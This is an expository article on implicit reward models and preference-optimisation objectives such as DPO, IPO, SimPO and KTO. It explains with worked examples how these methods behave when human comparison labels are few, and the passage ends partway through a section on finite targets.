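# Implicit reward models and preference-based training objectives when labels are few

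## Preference pairs, reward models and what "few labels" means

Preference-based training methods adjust a language model using comparisons instead of written examples. An annotator reads two outputs for the same input and marks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the marked one and less likely to produce outputs like the other. Developers of chat assistants use these methods late in training, for qualities such as tone and helpfulness that people recognise easily but struggle to define.

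A model trained this way can also judge outputs. Its score for an output, called an implicit reward, is a constant times the difference between the log-probability the model now gives that output and the log-probability a frozen earlier copy gives it. If this score is good, a small set of human comparisons yields both a better generator and a way to label more data with very little extra work. The question here is whether the score is good when the comparisons are few, and "few" has at least four meanings.

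Human comparisons are expensive. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (latest edition September 2026), Lambert (2025) estimates that one human judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while a judgement from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased, so AI labels can't simply replace human ones. In some subjects, such as mathematics, a program can often create the label automatically by checking which of two answers is correct.

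### The log-probability of an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given an input and whatever part of the output already exists, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole output is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. Products of many small numbers become unmanageably tiny, so in practice everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

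log π(output | input) = log π(token 1 | input) + log π(token 2 | input, token 1) + …

Here π is the policy, the standard name for the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each input.

Suppose an output has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. Their product is 0.09, and the output's log-probability is the sum of their natural logarithms, −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11, or about −2.41. An output of 200 tokens with a probability of 0.5 at each step has a log-probability of about −139. Long outputs therefore get low values however good they are, which is one reason raw log-probability is a poor measure of quality. It also depends on the exact tokens, so two sentences that mean the same thing in different words have separate log-probabilities, which need not rise or fall together during training.

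### From comparisons to scores

A preference pair consists of one input and two outputs, one of which an annotator marked as better. The marked output is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". Lambert points out that "chosen" often does not mean correct, because both outputs may be wrong and the chosen one merely less wrong or clearer. Annotators often give more detail than a choice, such as a rating on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but training commonly reduces this to a single bit.

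To get from such bits to scores, almost everyone uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and that also describes the ranking of chess players. The Bradley-Terry model gives every output a hidden score and supposes that

P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(score of chosen − score of rejected),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The score difference is the margin. Let one output have a score of 1.85 and the other 1.00. The margin is 0.85, e^(−0.85) is about 0.43, and 1 / 1.43 is about 0.70. So annotators should pick the first output about seven times in ten. A margin of 0 gives an even chance, and a margin of 3 gives about 0.95.

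The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both scores leaves every prediction unchanged, so a score of 1.85 means nothing by itself, and scores for different inputs are not comparable without a further convention. The model also assumes that each output has one hidden score, shared by all annotators. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, useful because it gives a simple loss. That seems right, because the formula can give the same probability of 0.70 for a population in which everybody wavers and for one in which 70% of people firmly want the first output and 30% firmly want the second.

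An explicit reward model is a language model converted to output a score. The developer adds one small layer that turns the network's internal representation of the finished text, a long list of numbers, into a single number. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters, and applied the added layer to the representation at the token that ends the output. Training adjusts the parameters to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences. According to Lambert, developers usually make only one pass through the data because reward models overfit easily.

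The usual test of a reward model is its ranking accuracy, the share of unseen preference pairs in which the chosen output gets the higher score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie as half. If a model ranks 150 of 200 test pairs correctly and ties on 10, its accuracy is 155 / 200, or 77.5%. Random guessing gives 50%. The measure ignores the size of the margin, so barely correct and confidently correct rankings count the same. It is also imprecise on small test sets. With 200 pairs, chance alone moves the figure by about three percentage points in either direction, and often by more.

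### Two stages, and then one

Explicit reward models entered language-model training as half of a two-stage procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard version. Developers begin with a language model that they have already fine-tuned on good examples of the task. They sample two outputs per input from it, ask annotators to choose, and fit a reward model to the choices. In the second stage they hold the reward model fixed and train the policy against it. The policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts probability towards outputs with a high value of

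reward − β × (log-probability under the policy − log-probability under the reference model).

The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, and β (beta) is a positive constant. If β is 0.1 and training has moved an output's log-probability from −50 to −40, the penalty is 0.1 × 10 = 1. The change improves the objective only if the output's reward exceeds that of the alternatives by enough to offset this penalty.

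The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on a limited range of text. Its scores are reliable near the outputs that annotators compared, but without the penalty the policy will produce strange outputs that score higher than they should. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty also preserves variety, since an unconstrained policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

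Preference optimisation merges the two stages. For any reward function, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty has an exact formula, which Rafailov and colleagues rearranged to express the reward in terms of the policy. This implicit reward, β times the log-probability ratio between the policy and the reference model, replaces the reward model's score in the Bradley-Terry formula, so gradient descent can fit the policy directly to the pairs. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh sampling during training. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that the two routes produce equally good policies if both models are flexible enough to represent the right answer and data are unlimited, a condition that fails when labels are few.

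### Four ways for labels to be few

A team that can pay for 3,000 human judgements has few labels by any standard, whereas MultiPref, a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers, has about 10,000 pairs with four judgements each. The problems that arise depend on how the team uses its labels.

**Few pairs.** The team can collect 3,000 different pairs and have one person judge each. Labels are then scarce in the simplest sense, because the number of pairs, n, is small. Estimates of the hidden scores get worse as n shrinks. Experimenters usually imitate this scarcity by training on a random fraction of a larger dataset while keeping the test set unchanged, as in *ResponseRank* (2025). This design is reasonable, but a random tenth of a dataset also contains fewer subjects and fewer judgements from each annotator, so a drop in accuracy may not be due to the number of pairs alone.

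With 3,000 judgements spread over 3,000 pairs, each pair gets only one label. If the true probability that an annotator prefers the better response is 0.70, that label is wrong 30% of the time. The team could instead buy three judgements on each of 1,000 pairs and take the majority, which is wrong about 22% of the time. This reduces label error modestly, but the team gives up two thirds of its pairs.

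Datasets with several annotators per pair show how often this matters in practice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual judgements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. Leaving aside pairs on which everybody saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found that annotators disagreed about which output was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example in which 22 annotators split 11 to 11 between two summaries of a post about a road trip. If a dataset had only one label for that pair, the label would be effectively random but would look the same as one on which all annotators agreed.

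Such datasets are common. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) used four datasets. In one of them, most comparisons had a single labeller, and the researchers dropped those comparisons because measuring disagreement requires at least two opinions.

It is less clear whether single labels harm training, because random errors partly cancel over many pairs. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of chatbots in commercial use, had three annotators judge each pair and trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the unanimous pairs, all the labels including conflicting ones, and one randomly drawn label per pair. It concluded that a model can often learn robust patterns from noisy, conflicting judgements. But on a test set with one random label per pair, trained models looked almost the same as untrained ones, and the study considered several reviews per test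 pair essential for detecting improvement. Part of the reason is that noisy test labels limit measured accuracy. If the response with the higher hidden score has a 0.70 probability of being preferred in every test pair, a scorer that knows the hidden scores perfectly still has an expected accuracy of only 70%.

Zhang and colleagues would object to the word "errors". In their analysis, more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters like length, complexity and ambiguous requests, where both annotators had a point. On that view, extra annotations can show that a pair has no single right label, as well as average away noise. The standard reward models they trained gave similar margins on divided pairs and pairs with strong agreement, even when the training data included every annotator's label. They then built reward models that predict a distribution of rewards for each output instead of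 a single number. These separated divided pairs from agreed ones better, raising AUROC by 0.16 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

**Few distinct outputs or subjects.** A large set of pairs can cover few outputs or only one subject. Ranking six outputs for one input yields 15 pairs, so 200 inputs yield 3,000 pairs from only 1,200 outputs. If all the inputs are cooking questions, the scores for legal advice depend on whatever the language model retained from its earlier training. *From Approximation to Emergence* states formally that the data do not determine the reward outside the range of the comparisons, and that many different scoring functions fit the data equally well. Having more annotators compare the same pairs would not help.

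Researchers study this gap using two kinds of shift, which can give different results. In a token-level shift, the test outputs mean the same as the training outputs but use different words, as in a paraphrase or translation. In a domain shift, the test material covers another subject or task, such as computer code after training on general chat.

**Examples of one class or one group of annotators can be scarce** even in a large and varied dataset, and these may be the cases that matter. Suppose the team wants to detect threats in messages and only 30 of 3,000 examples are threats. A classifier that never flags a threat is right 99% of the time. Similarly, if 5% of annotators need short, plain answers, their 150 of the 3,000 judgements barely affect the average score, and a majority vote on each pair may discard them altogether.

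Groups with few labels also limit the methods available. One technique in *ResponseRank* compares judgements made by the same annotator. The paper uses MultiPref, whose judgements came from 227 annotators, and drawing single comparisons at random would have left some of them with only one comparison each, too few for the technique.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Mathematical analyses start from explicit assumptions, typically that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and derive how fast error falls as n grows. Shi and colleagues work this way, with one label drawn for each pair. Such a proof can show that one method needs more pairs than another in a stated setting, and why. However, real language models and annotators usually resemble that setting only loosely.

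Controlled comparisons hold the data, the loss function and the starting language model fixed and change only how the network produces the score. Any difference in ranking accuracy is then very likely due to the type of score. Razin and colleagues ran this kind of comparison with six language models and three random seeds for each configuration. But a comparison at one dataset size cannot show whether the difference grows or shrinks as the number of labels falls.

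The most direct evidence of what a label is worth comes from experiments that change the number of labelled pairs or the rule for picking them. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) compares a model trained on the pairs from a selected tenth of the inputs with one trained on all the human-labelled pairs. Such experiments need careful reading, because the benefit of good selection can be mistaken for a method's ability to cope with few labels, and because the selection rule may itself rely on a reward model trained on plenty of labels elsewhere.

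In self-labelling experiments, researchers use a model's own scores to select the chosen output in each unlabelled pair, then continue training on those pairs. These experiments can show whether self-labelling makes a few human labels more useful. The training can also make a model more consistent with its own mistakes, so the results are convincing only if the final test uses judgements the model had no part in making.

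## How the implicit reward is computed from two log-probabilities

Computing the implicit reward for a finished output requires only two log-probabilities, one from the policy and one from the reference model, so neither model has to generate text. The scaled difference between these log-probabilities can be treated as a reward because of the objective that RLHF maximises in its second stage.

### From the objective to the formula

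Fix one input x and write r(x, y) for the reward of output y. The objective is

average of r(x, y) under π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from the policy, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). It is zero if the two models give every output the same probability and positive otherwise. Both averages run over the policy's outputs, so they combine into one sum:

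Σ π(y | x) × [r(x, y) − β log π(y | x) + β log π_ref(y | x)].

Because r equals β log exp(r / β), the bracket is −β times the difference between log π(y | x) and log of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β). That makes the whole sum look like another KL divergence, except that the weights π_ref exp(r / β) don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total,

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β),

turns them into a proper distribution, π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x), and the objective becomes

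−β × KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x).

The policy appears only in the first term, which is never above zero and reaches zero when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Its probability for each output is the reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divided by Z(x).

This much was known before DPO. Rafailov and colleagues then solved the formula for the reward:

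r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The first term needs only two log-probabilities. The second, β log Z(x), is infeasible to compute exactly because Z(x) is a sum over all possible outputs, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^1000 outputs of 200 tokens. But Z(x) is the same for every output to a given input, so β log Z(x) cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards for the same input. DPO fits the remaining difference to the annotators' choices, and the first term on its own is the implicit reward. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) repeats the argument for diffusion models, a common type of image generator, so the argument isn't specific to text.

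### A worked pair

Let β be 0.1, and suppose the two models give these log-probabilities:

| Output | Policy | Reference | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −42 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Rejected | −55 | −50 | −5 | −0.5 |

The margin is 0.7, and sigmoid(0.7) is about 0.67, so the model predicts that annotators pick the first output two times in three, even though the chosen output is now about 7 times as likely as under the reference and the rejected one about 1/148 as likely. With β at 0.5, the same log-probabilities would give a margin of 3.5 and a predicted preference of 0.97. Changing β after training multiplies every margin by the same factor, so the rankings stay the same.

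A good output can have a negative score. If the policy's log-probabilities were −45 and −60, both outputs would have lost probability and the rewards would be −0.3 and −1.0, with the margin still 0.7. Negative scores are normal. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the average implicit reward over outputs sampled from the reference model equals −β × KL(π_ref ‖ π), which can never be positive. Developers often make the reference by fine-tuning on the chosen outputs. Those outputs then resemble samples from the reference, so their average score should fall below zero as training proceeds.

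### Which scores are comparable

Suppose an input has only three possible outputs, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true rewards 0, 0.1 and 0.2. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives them probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Their implicit rewards are about −0.103, −0.003 and 0.097. Each is lower than the true reward by the same amount, β log Z(x) ≈ 0.103, so the differences between them are correct.

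Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the input. Equivalent functions predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy, so comparisons cannot distinguish them, however many are collected. Under mild assumptions, each family of equivalent functions contains one that has the form of an implicit reward, the one for which Z(x) is 1 for every input. Using the implicit reward therefore doesn't limit how outputs to the same input can be ranked.

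Scores for different inputs are not directly comparable because they omit β log Z(x), which varies with the input. This term is a kind of average of the reward over the reference model's outputs, weighted towards the best ones. An implicit reward therefore measures how much better an output is than the reference model's usual output for that input. For example, suppose the reference model answers one mathematics question correctly 95% of the time and another 1% of the time. If training removes all wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their old proportions, right answers to the easy question become 1/0.95 times as likely, and those to the hard question become 100 times as likely. At β = 0.1, their scores are about 0.005 and 0.46, although all of them are equally correct.

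A filter that kept outputs with scores above 0.1 would throw away every right answer to the easy question. A threshold of 0 isn't safe either, because a poor answer passes if the reference's answers to that question are usually worse. For the same reason, a higher average score on legal questions than on cooking questions does not mean that the legal answers are better. Margins are safer to compare across inputs because the offset has cancelled. A margin of 0.7 on one input and 0.2 on another can be compared as predictions of how strongly annotators will agree. Subtracting the mean score of several outputs to the same input also removes the offset, though the result is still only a relative score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a study of attempts to correct biased rewards, analyses implicit rewards using a centred correction because these rewards are fixed only up to this offset.

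### The score of each token

An output's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and so is its implicit reward:

implicit reward = Σ β × [log π(token | input, earlier tokens) − log π_ref(token | input, earlier tokens)].

The chosen output's 0.2 might come almost entirely from one token whose probability rose from 0.1 to 0.74, with the other terms close to zero. It is tempting to read each term as the quality of that token, but Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues give it a more precise meaning. They treat writing as a series of decisions and give every unfinished text a value, roughly the reward that the best policy can still expect from there, less the penalty. For the best policy, a token's term equals

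reward for the token + value after it − value before it.

Reinforcement-learning researchers call this quantity the advantage. A token that receives no reward itself can still have a high advantage if it makes a good ending more likely. In the sum over tokens, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so the only value left is that of the input, which cancels when the two responses in a pair are compared.

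Comparisons between whole outputs can't show where in the text the reward comes from. Moving 0.1 of reward from the last token of every output to the first doesn't change any output's total, so the predicted choices stay the same. The token terms are one consistent way to divide the total.

There is little direct evidence that this division is useful. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250k and the job to a management position. The token scores changed mainly at the two errors. This is encouraging, but it comes from a handful of examples, and the researchers asked for a larger study.

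### Implicit process rewards

Developers want scores for unfinished outputs mostly in mathematics and programming, where a process reward model judges each step of a solution. Training one normally requires a label for every step. Human step labels are expensive, and the usual automatic method is to complete each partial solution many times and count how often the result is correct. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) instead train only on whether the whole solution is correct. They represent the score as an implicit reward and compute step scores from its token terms.

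Their justification concerns the running total of the terms up to some point in the text. They prove that

running total = β log (average of exp(final score / β)),

where the average is over completions written by the reference model. The proof works backwards from the end. For the next token, the average of π / π_ref under the reference is Σ π_ref × (π / π_ref) = Σ π = 1. Each further token therefore multiplies the exponentiated score by a factor that averages 1, and the running total already equals the exponential average of all possible final scores. This average lies between the ordinary mean of the final scores and their maximum.

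The proof uses only the fact that the policy's probabilities add up to 1, so it holds for any two language models, trained or untrained. It guarantees that step scores agree with the model's own final scores. If training on a few labels has produced poor final scores, the step scores will be poor too. The proof does not establish whether a model can learn good token-level values from few pairs, which is a statistical question.

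The method worked well on mathematics. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, then used it to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions from three models, one of which was the same Llama model. The three models averaged 39.1% correct without selection and 50.4% with a scorer trained with DPO. The researchers' own version of Math-Shepherd, a method that labels steps by repeated completion, averaged 47.8%. An implicit variant that learns from single solutions instead of pairs averaged 48.4%, and Math-Shepherd needed roughly 39 times as much computation. This variant treats sigmoid(implicit reward) as the probability that a solution is correct. It still helped with only one labelled solution per problem, whereas DPO did badly with two, partly because two solutions are often both right or both wrong and then form no pair.

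A developer who wants both a scorer and a better generator from one small set of labels may need to keep two models. The original Llama model solved 45.2% of the test problems. After DPO training, it was the best scorer in the comparison but solved only 25.8%. The worst scorer, trained with a method called KTO, was the only one that improved as a solver, to 46.6%.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the token terms as rewards in reinforcement learning. Its method, PRIME, starts the scorer as a copy of the reference model, so every token initially scores zero. A program checks each new solution, the scorer trains on the results, and the policy then trains on both the token scores and the results. PRIME also subtracts the average score of the other solutions to the same problem, which removes the input's offset. After 240 training steps, the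 policy averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for training on the program's results alone. Each step took 680 seconds with PRIME and 531 seconds without it.

Fresh labels made a large difference to the scorer's accuracy. A scorer pretrained on 500,000 extra solutions and then frozen was accurate at first, but became less so as the policy's solutions grew less like the ones the scorer was trained on. Scorers that were also trained on new solutions improved. PRIME can keep training its scorer because a program labels new solutions at almost no cost. A team with 3,000 human judgements can't copy this method directly.

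The meaning of "implicit" has since broadened. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) applies the word to almost any method that gets step scores without step labels, including those that copy the correctness of the final answer onto the steps. The identity above does not cover those methods.

### Output length

Subtracting the reference's log-probability removes much of the penalty that raw log-probability places on long outputs, because both models' values fall as the text grows, but the score still depends on length. If training changes the policy's tone slightly, adding 0.02 to the log-probability of each token on average, then at β = 0.1 this contributes 0.1 to the score of a 50-token output and 1.0 to that of a 500-token output. So in a long answer, small, uniform changes can outweigh one important error.

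In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) measured the rank correlation between output length and a trained model's average log-probability per token. It was 0.82 for training on summed log-probabilities without a reference model, 0.59 for DPO, and 0.34 for their own method, which divides by length. The reference model seems to reduce the correlation without removing it. Despite their higher correlation, the DPO models produced outputs about as long as those of the length-normalised models. Another variant, R-DPO, adds a multiple of the length difference to the margin during training. This term can account for some of the annotators' preference for long outputs, so the policy has less of that preference to learn.

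### Scores without a reference model

Sometimes the reference model is unavailable, or running a second model takes too much compute. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests reward models on altered inputs, sets a missing reference's probability to 1. The score is then β log π(y | x), which keeps the log-probability's full dependence on length. Even a reference that assigns every token the same probability would contribute a constant only if the outputs had equal length. With 100,000 equally likely tokens, the reference's log-probability drops by 11.5 per token, so including it would raise the scores of longer outputs more.

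Yuan and colleagues nevertheless got almost the same average accuracy with the reference model (50.4%) as when they left it out of both training and scoring (50.3%). Their reference model had already been through preference training and scored 45.8% by its log-probabilities alone, so subtracting those log-probabilities may have removed useful information. They also judged each solution by its lowest-scoring step, which probably makes total length matter less than it would in a sum. The result could differ with a weaker reference model or a different kind of task.

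SimPO omits the reference model by design and uses β times the average log-probability per token as the reward. If the chosen output in the worked pair has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 50, their averages under the policy are −1.0 and −1.1, so the chosen output has the higher reward. If the rejected output had 60 tokens instead, its average would be about −0.92 and it would have the higher reward, even with the same total log-probabilities under both models.

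Meng and colleagues made this choice because a policy generates text from its own probabilities, without consulting a reference. DPO can therefore rank a pair correctly while the policy still finds the rejected output more likely. Suppose the chosen output's log-probability rises from −65 to −60 and the rejected output's falls from −38 to −40. The implicit rewards, 0.5 and −0.2, are in the right order, but the policy remains far more likely to write the rejected output. Comparing average log-probabilities per token, Meng and colleagues found this conflict in almost half of the training pairs that DPO ranked correctly. SimPO's scores also ranked unseen pairs more accurately than DPO's. SimPO's performance depended heavily on dividing by length. Without this step, one model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated chat benchmark, fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

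ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) also starts from the average log-probability. It converts the average into a probability p and uses the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), as the score. For averages of −1.0 and −1.1, p is 0.37 and 0.33, and the scores are about −0.54 and −0.70. Since the odds rise with p, ORPO and SimPO rank any two outputs identically when given the same policy, but they train the policy differently.

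Without the reference, the derivation also no longer applies, so neither score is the reward for which the policy best balances reward against closeness to a reference. Neither method has a built-in penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with careful tuning, but they accept that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates. Comparisons across inputs also remain unreliable, because average log-probability depends on how predictable the wording is, and a routine apology can score higher than an excellent poem.

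### When the implicit and explicit rewards agree

The derivation makes the implicit reward as expressive as an explicit one, provided that the policy can represent any distribution. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) proves that if a reward function exactly minimises the reward-model loss, the best policy for that reward is also the best policy for DPO. But an actual language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of input and output, so the implicit rewards it can express are only a subset of all reward functions, as *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out. An explicit reward model is also limited, but in a different way, because its score comes from an added layer and doesn't have to double as a set of next-token probabilities.

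Scarce labels weaken the result further, because two training procedures can produce different reward functions that fit the same few comparisons equally well. If each pair has one label and the labels don't contradict each other, a sufficiently flexible model can always reduce the loss by widening the margins, so the loss has no exact minimiser and the final scores depend on when training stops. Outside the labelled pairs, the scores depend on how each network generalises. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) argues that the implicit reward's quality is tied to how well the language model generates text. To score a paraphrase of a chosen output well, the policy must have shifted probability towards words that the annotators never saw.

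## Losses built on the margin, and what they do with one label per pair

In DPO, the annotators' choices affect the policy only through the implicit-reward margin, m. A loss function converts m into a penalty, and training lowers the average penalty over the pairs. DPO's successors mostly keep this scheme and change the penalty, the scores used to compute m, or both. These differences matter most once the policy ranks the training pairs correctly, which a large model learns to do quickly when there are few pairs.

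For a single pair, gradient descent changes the parameters in proportion to

weight × β × [gradient of log π(chosen) − gradient of log π(rejected)].

The bracketed term is the direction that makes the chosen output more likely relative to the rejected one. It doesn't include the reference model, whose parameters are fixed. The weight is the rate at which the loss falls as the margin m grows. A pair with a positive weight pushes the margin wider, one with a negative weight pushes it narrower, and one with zero weight adds nothing to the update.

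### The penalties and their gradient weights

DPO's penalty is the logistic loss, −log sigmoid(m). Its weight, 1 − sigmoid(m), is always above zero and equals the model's current probability that the annotator would make the opposite choice. A margin of 0.7 gives a weight of 0.33. As *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, the weight is large where the policy ranks a pair wrongly and small where the margin is already wide.

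Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) penalises the squared distance between the margin m and a finite target, (m − 1/2)², so its weight is 1 − 2m. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the loss in this form. Other papers leave β out of the margin and set the target to 1/(2β), which only multiplies the loss by a constant.

The target comes from IPO valuing preferences differently from RLHF and DPO. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out a general objective in which the policy maximises some function of p, the probability that annotators prefer its output, minus the usual KL penalty. RLHF and DPO use the function log(p / (1 − p)), so raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3, and the value grows without limit as p approaches 1. IPO uses p itself, so the same increase adds only 0.009 and the value cannot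 exceed 1.

SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) uses a hinge loss, max(0, δ − m), usually with plain log-probabilities as the scores. The weight is 1 when the margin m is below the threshold δ and 0 otherwise.

A fourth family keeps the logistic loss but subtracts an offset γ from the margin, giving −log sigmoid(m − γ) and a weight of sigmoid(γ − m). *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this form to cover both ODPO, which applies the offset to DPO's implicit rewards, and SimPO, which applies it to length-normalised log-probabilities. The offset only shifts the logistic curve to the right, so the margin must be wider before the loss gets small, but there is still no upper limit on the margin.

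The table gives the weights at five margins. The last row is for DPO with label smoothing, which assumes each label has a 10% chance of being wrong.

| Loss | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 0.5 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Logistic, offset 1 (ODPO, SimPO) | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Hinge, threshold 1 (SLiC) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
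| Squared distance to 1/2 (IPO) | 5 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −7 |
| Logistic, smoothing 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.08 |

The weights can be compared only within a row, since the learning rate can rescale a whole row. IPO's weight at −2 is five times its weight at 0, while the logistic weight less than doubles. IPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs where the policy's preference most strongly contradicts the label, and in a small, noisy dataset some of those labels will be wrong.

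A single offset applies equally to pairs of nearly equal answers and pairs in which one answer is terrible. Sun and colleagues instead give each pair its own offset, recomputed during training to minimise the loss plus a penalty on unequal offsets. Lowering an offset reduces the loss most where the margin m is small, so pairs with small margins get small offsets and pairs with large margins get large ones. For example, lowering the offset from 1 to 0.5 for a pair with a margin of 0.2 reduces its weight from 0.69 to 0.57, while raising the offset from 1 to 1.5 for a pair with a margin of 2 increases its weight from 0.27 to 0.38.

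Sun and colleagues tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For Qwen-2.5-7B, per-pair offsets raised SimPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.1% to 39.0%, though the unadjusted rate rose only from 33.3% to 34.3%. The labels were plentiful and came from a strong reward model, which picked the best and worst of five answers to each prompt. The rule also relies on the policy's own margins to identify doubtful pairs. After training on few labels, a narrow margin may mean that the two answers are equally good or that the policy hasn't learned the difference yet, and the rule reduces the pair's weight in both cases.

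Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) doesn't need pairs. Each training example is one output with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the loss raises or lowers that output's log-probability relative to the reference. KTO treats gains and losses differently, an idea that *From Approximation to Emergence* traces to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. A company with 3,000 user ratings can train on them directly, even if no two ratings concern the same input. Without pairs, the input's offset, β log Z(x), doesn't cancel, so KTO has to measure outputs against an average baseline. On paired data, Sun and colleagues report unadjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 32.5% for KTO and 42.7% for DPO with Llama-3-8B, but 20.2% for both with Mistral-7B.

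### Why a single annotation has no best margin

Suppose 70% of annotators would prefer output A to output B. A team asks ten of them, and seven pick A. The average logistic loss for the pair is

−0.7 × log sigmoid(m) − 0.3 × log sigmoid(−m).

The loss has slope sigmoid(m) − 0.7, so it is lowest where sigmoid(m) = 0.7, at m = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. Above that margin, the three annotations against A push m down harder than the seven for A push it up. Training therefore settles where sigmoid(m) matches the share of annotations that pick A.

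Suppose the team asks only one person, who picks A. The observed preference is 1, so the loss is −log sigmoid(m), which is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.36 at 0.85, 0.049 at 3 and 0.0067 at 5. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. The annotator picks B three times in ten, and training then pushes the margin without limit in the wrong direction.

Adding annotators gives the loss a minimum only if they disagree. If each annotator has a 70% chance of preferring one response in a pair, three independent annotators will be unanimous 37% of the time, and the loss then has no minimum, just as with a single label. With ten annotators, the chance of unanimity is below 3%.

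Conflicting labels can also come from different pairs. If a model had to give the same margin to 100 similar pairs, each with one label, and 70 of the labels favoured the same kind of output, the best margin would again be 0.85. A scorer with few parameters often has to treat similar pairs this way, but a language model with billions of parameters can usually fit each of 3,000 pairs separately.

Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse the extreme case, in which no output appears in two pairs and the policy has a separate parameter for every output. A policy then minimises the DPO loss if it gives all rejected outputs zero probability and every chosen output a probability above zero. Since the chosen outputs' probabilities can be arbitrarily small, a policy can minimise the loss while putting nearly all its probability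 on outputs that appear nowhere in the data. Real networks share parameters between outputs, so the assumption of separate parameters is too strong. But Fisch and colleagues argue that the case is closer to practice than it looks, since most datasets have one or a few annotations per pair and policies have far more parameters than there are pairs.

β doesn't prevent this, even though it sets the strength of the KL penalty in the objective behind DPO. In that objective the penalty competes with a finite reward, but a pair with an observed preference of 1 implies an infinite difference in reward, which no finite penalty can balance. β does control how far the policy must move to reach a given margin. A predicted preference of 0.99 requires m = 4.6, so the log odds between the two outputs must shift from their value under the reference model by 46 at β = 0.1 and by 4.6 at β = 1. As Fisch and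 colleagues summarize it, β can slow the approach to the degenerate solution but can't change the solution that training approaches.

### Finite targets, smoothed labels and early stopping

IPO's squared loss does have a best margin with one label, 0.5. With ten annotations split seven to three, the best margin is 0.2, so a single label still produces too wide a margin, but the error is now bounded. β also limits movement again, because a margin of 0.5 means a shift of 5 in the log odds at β = 0.1 and 0.5 at β = 1.

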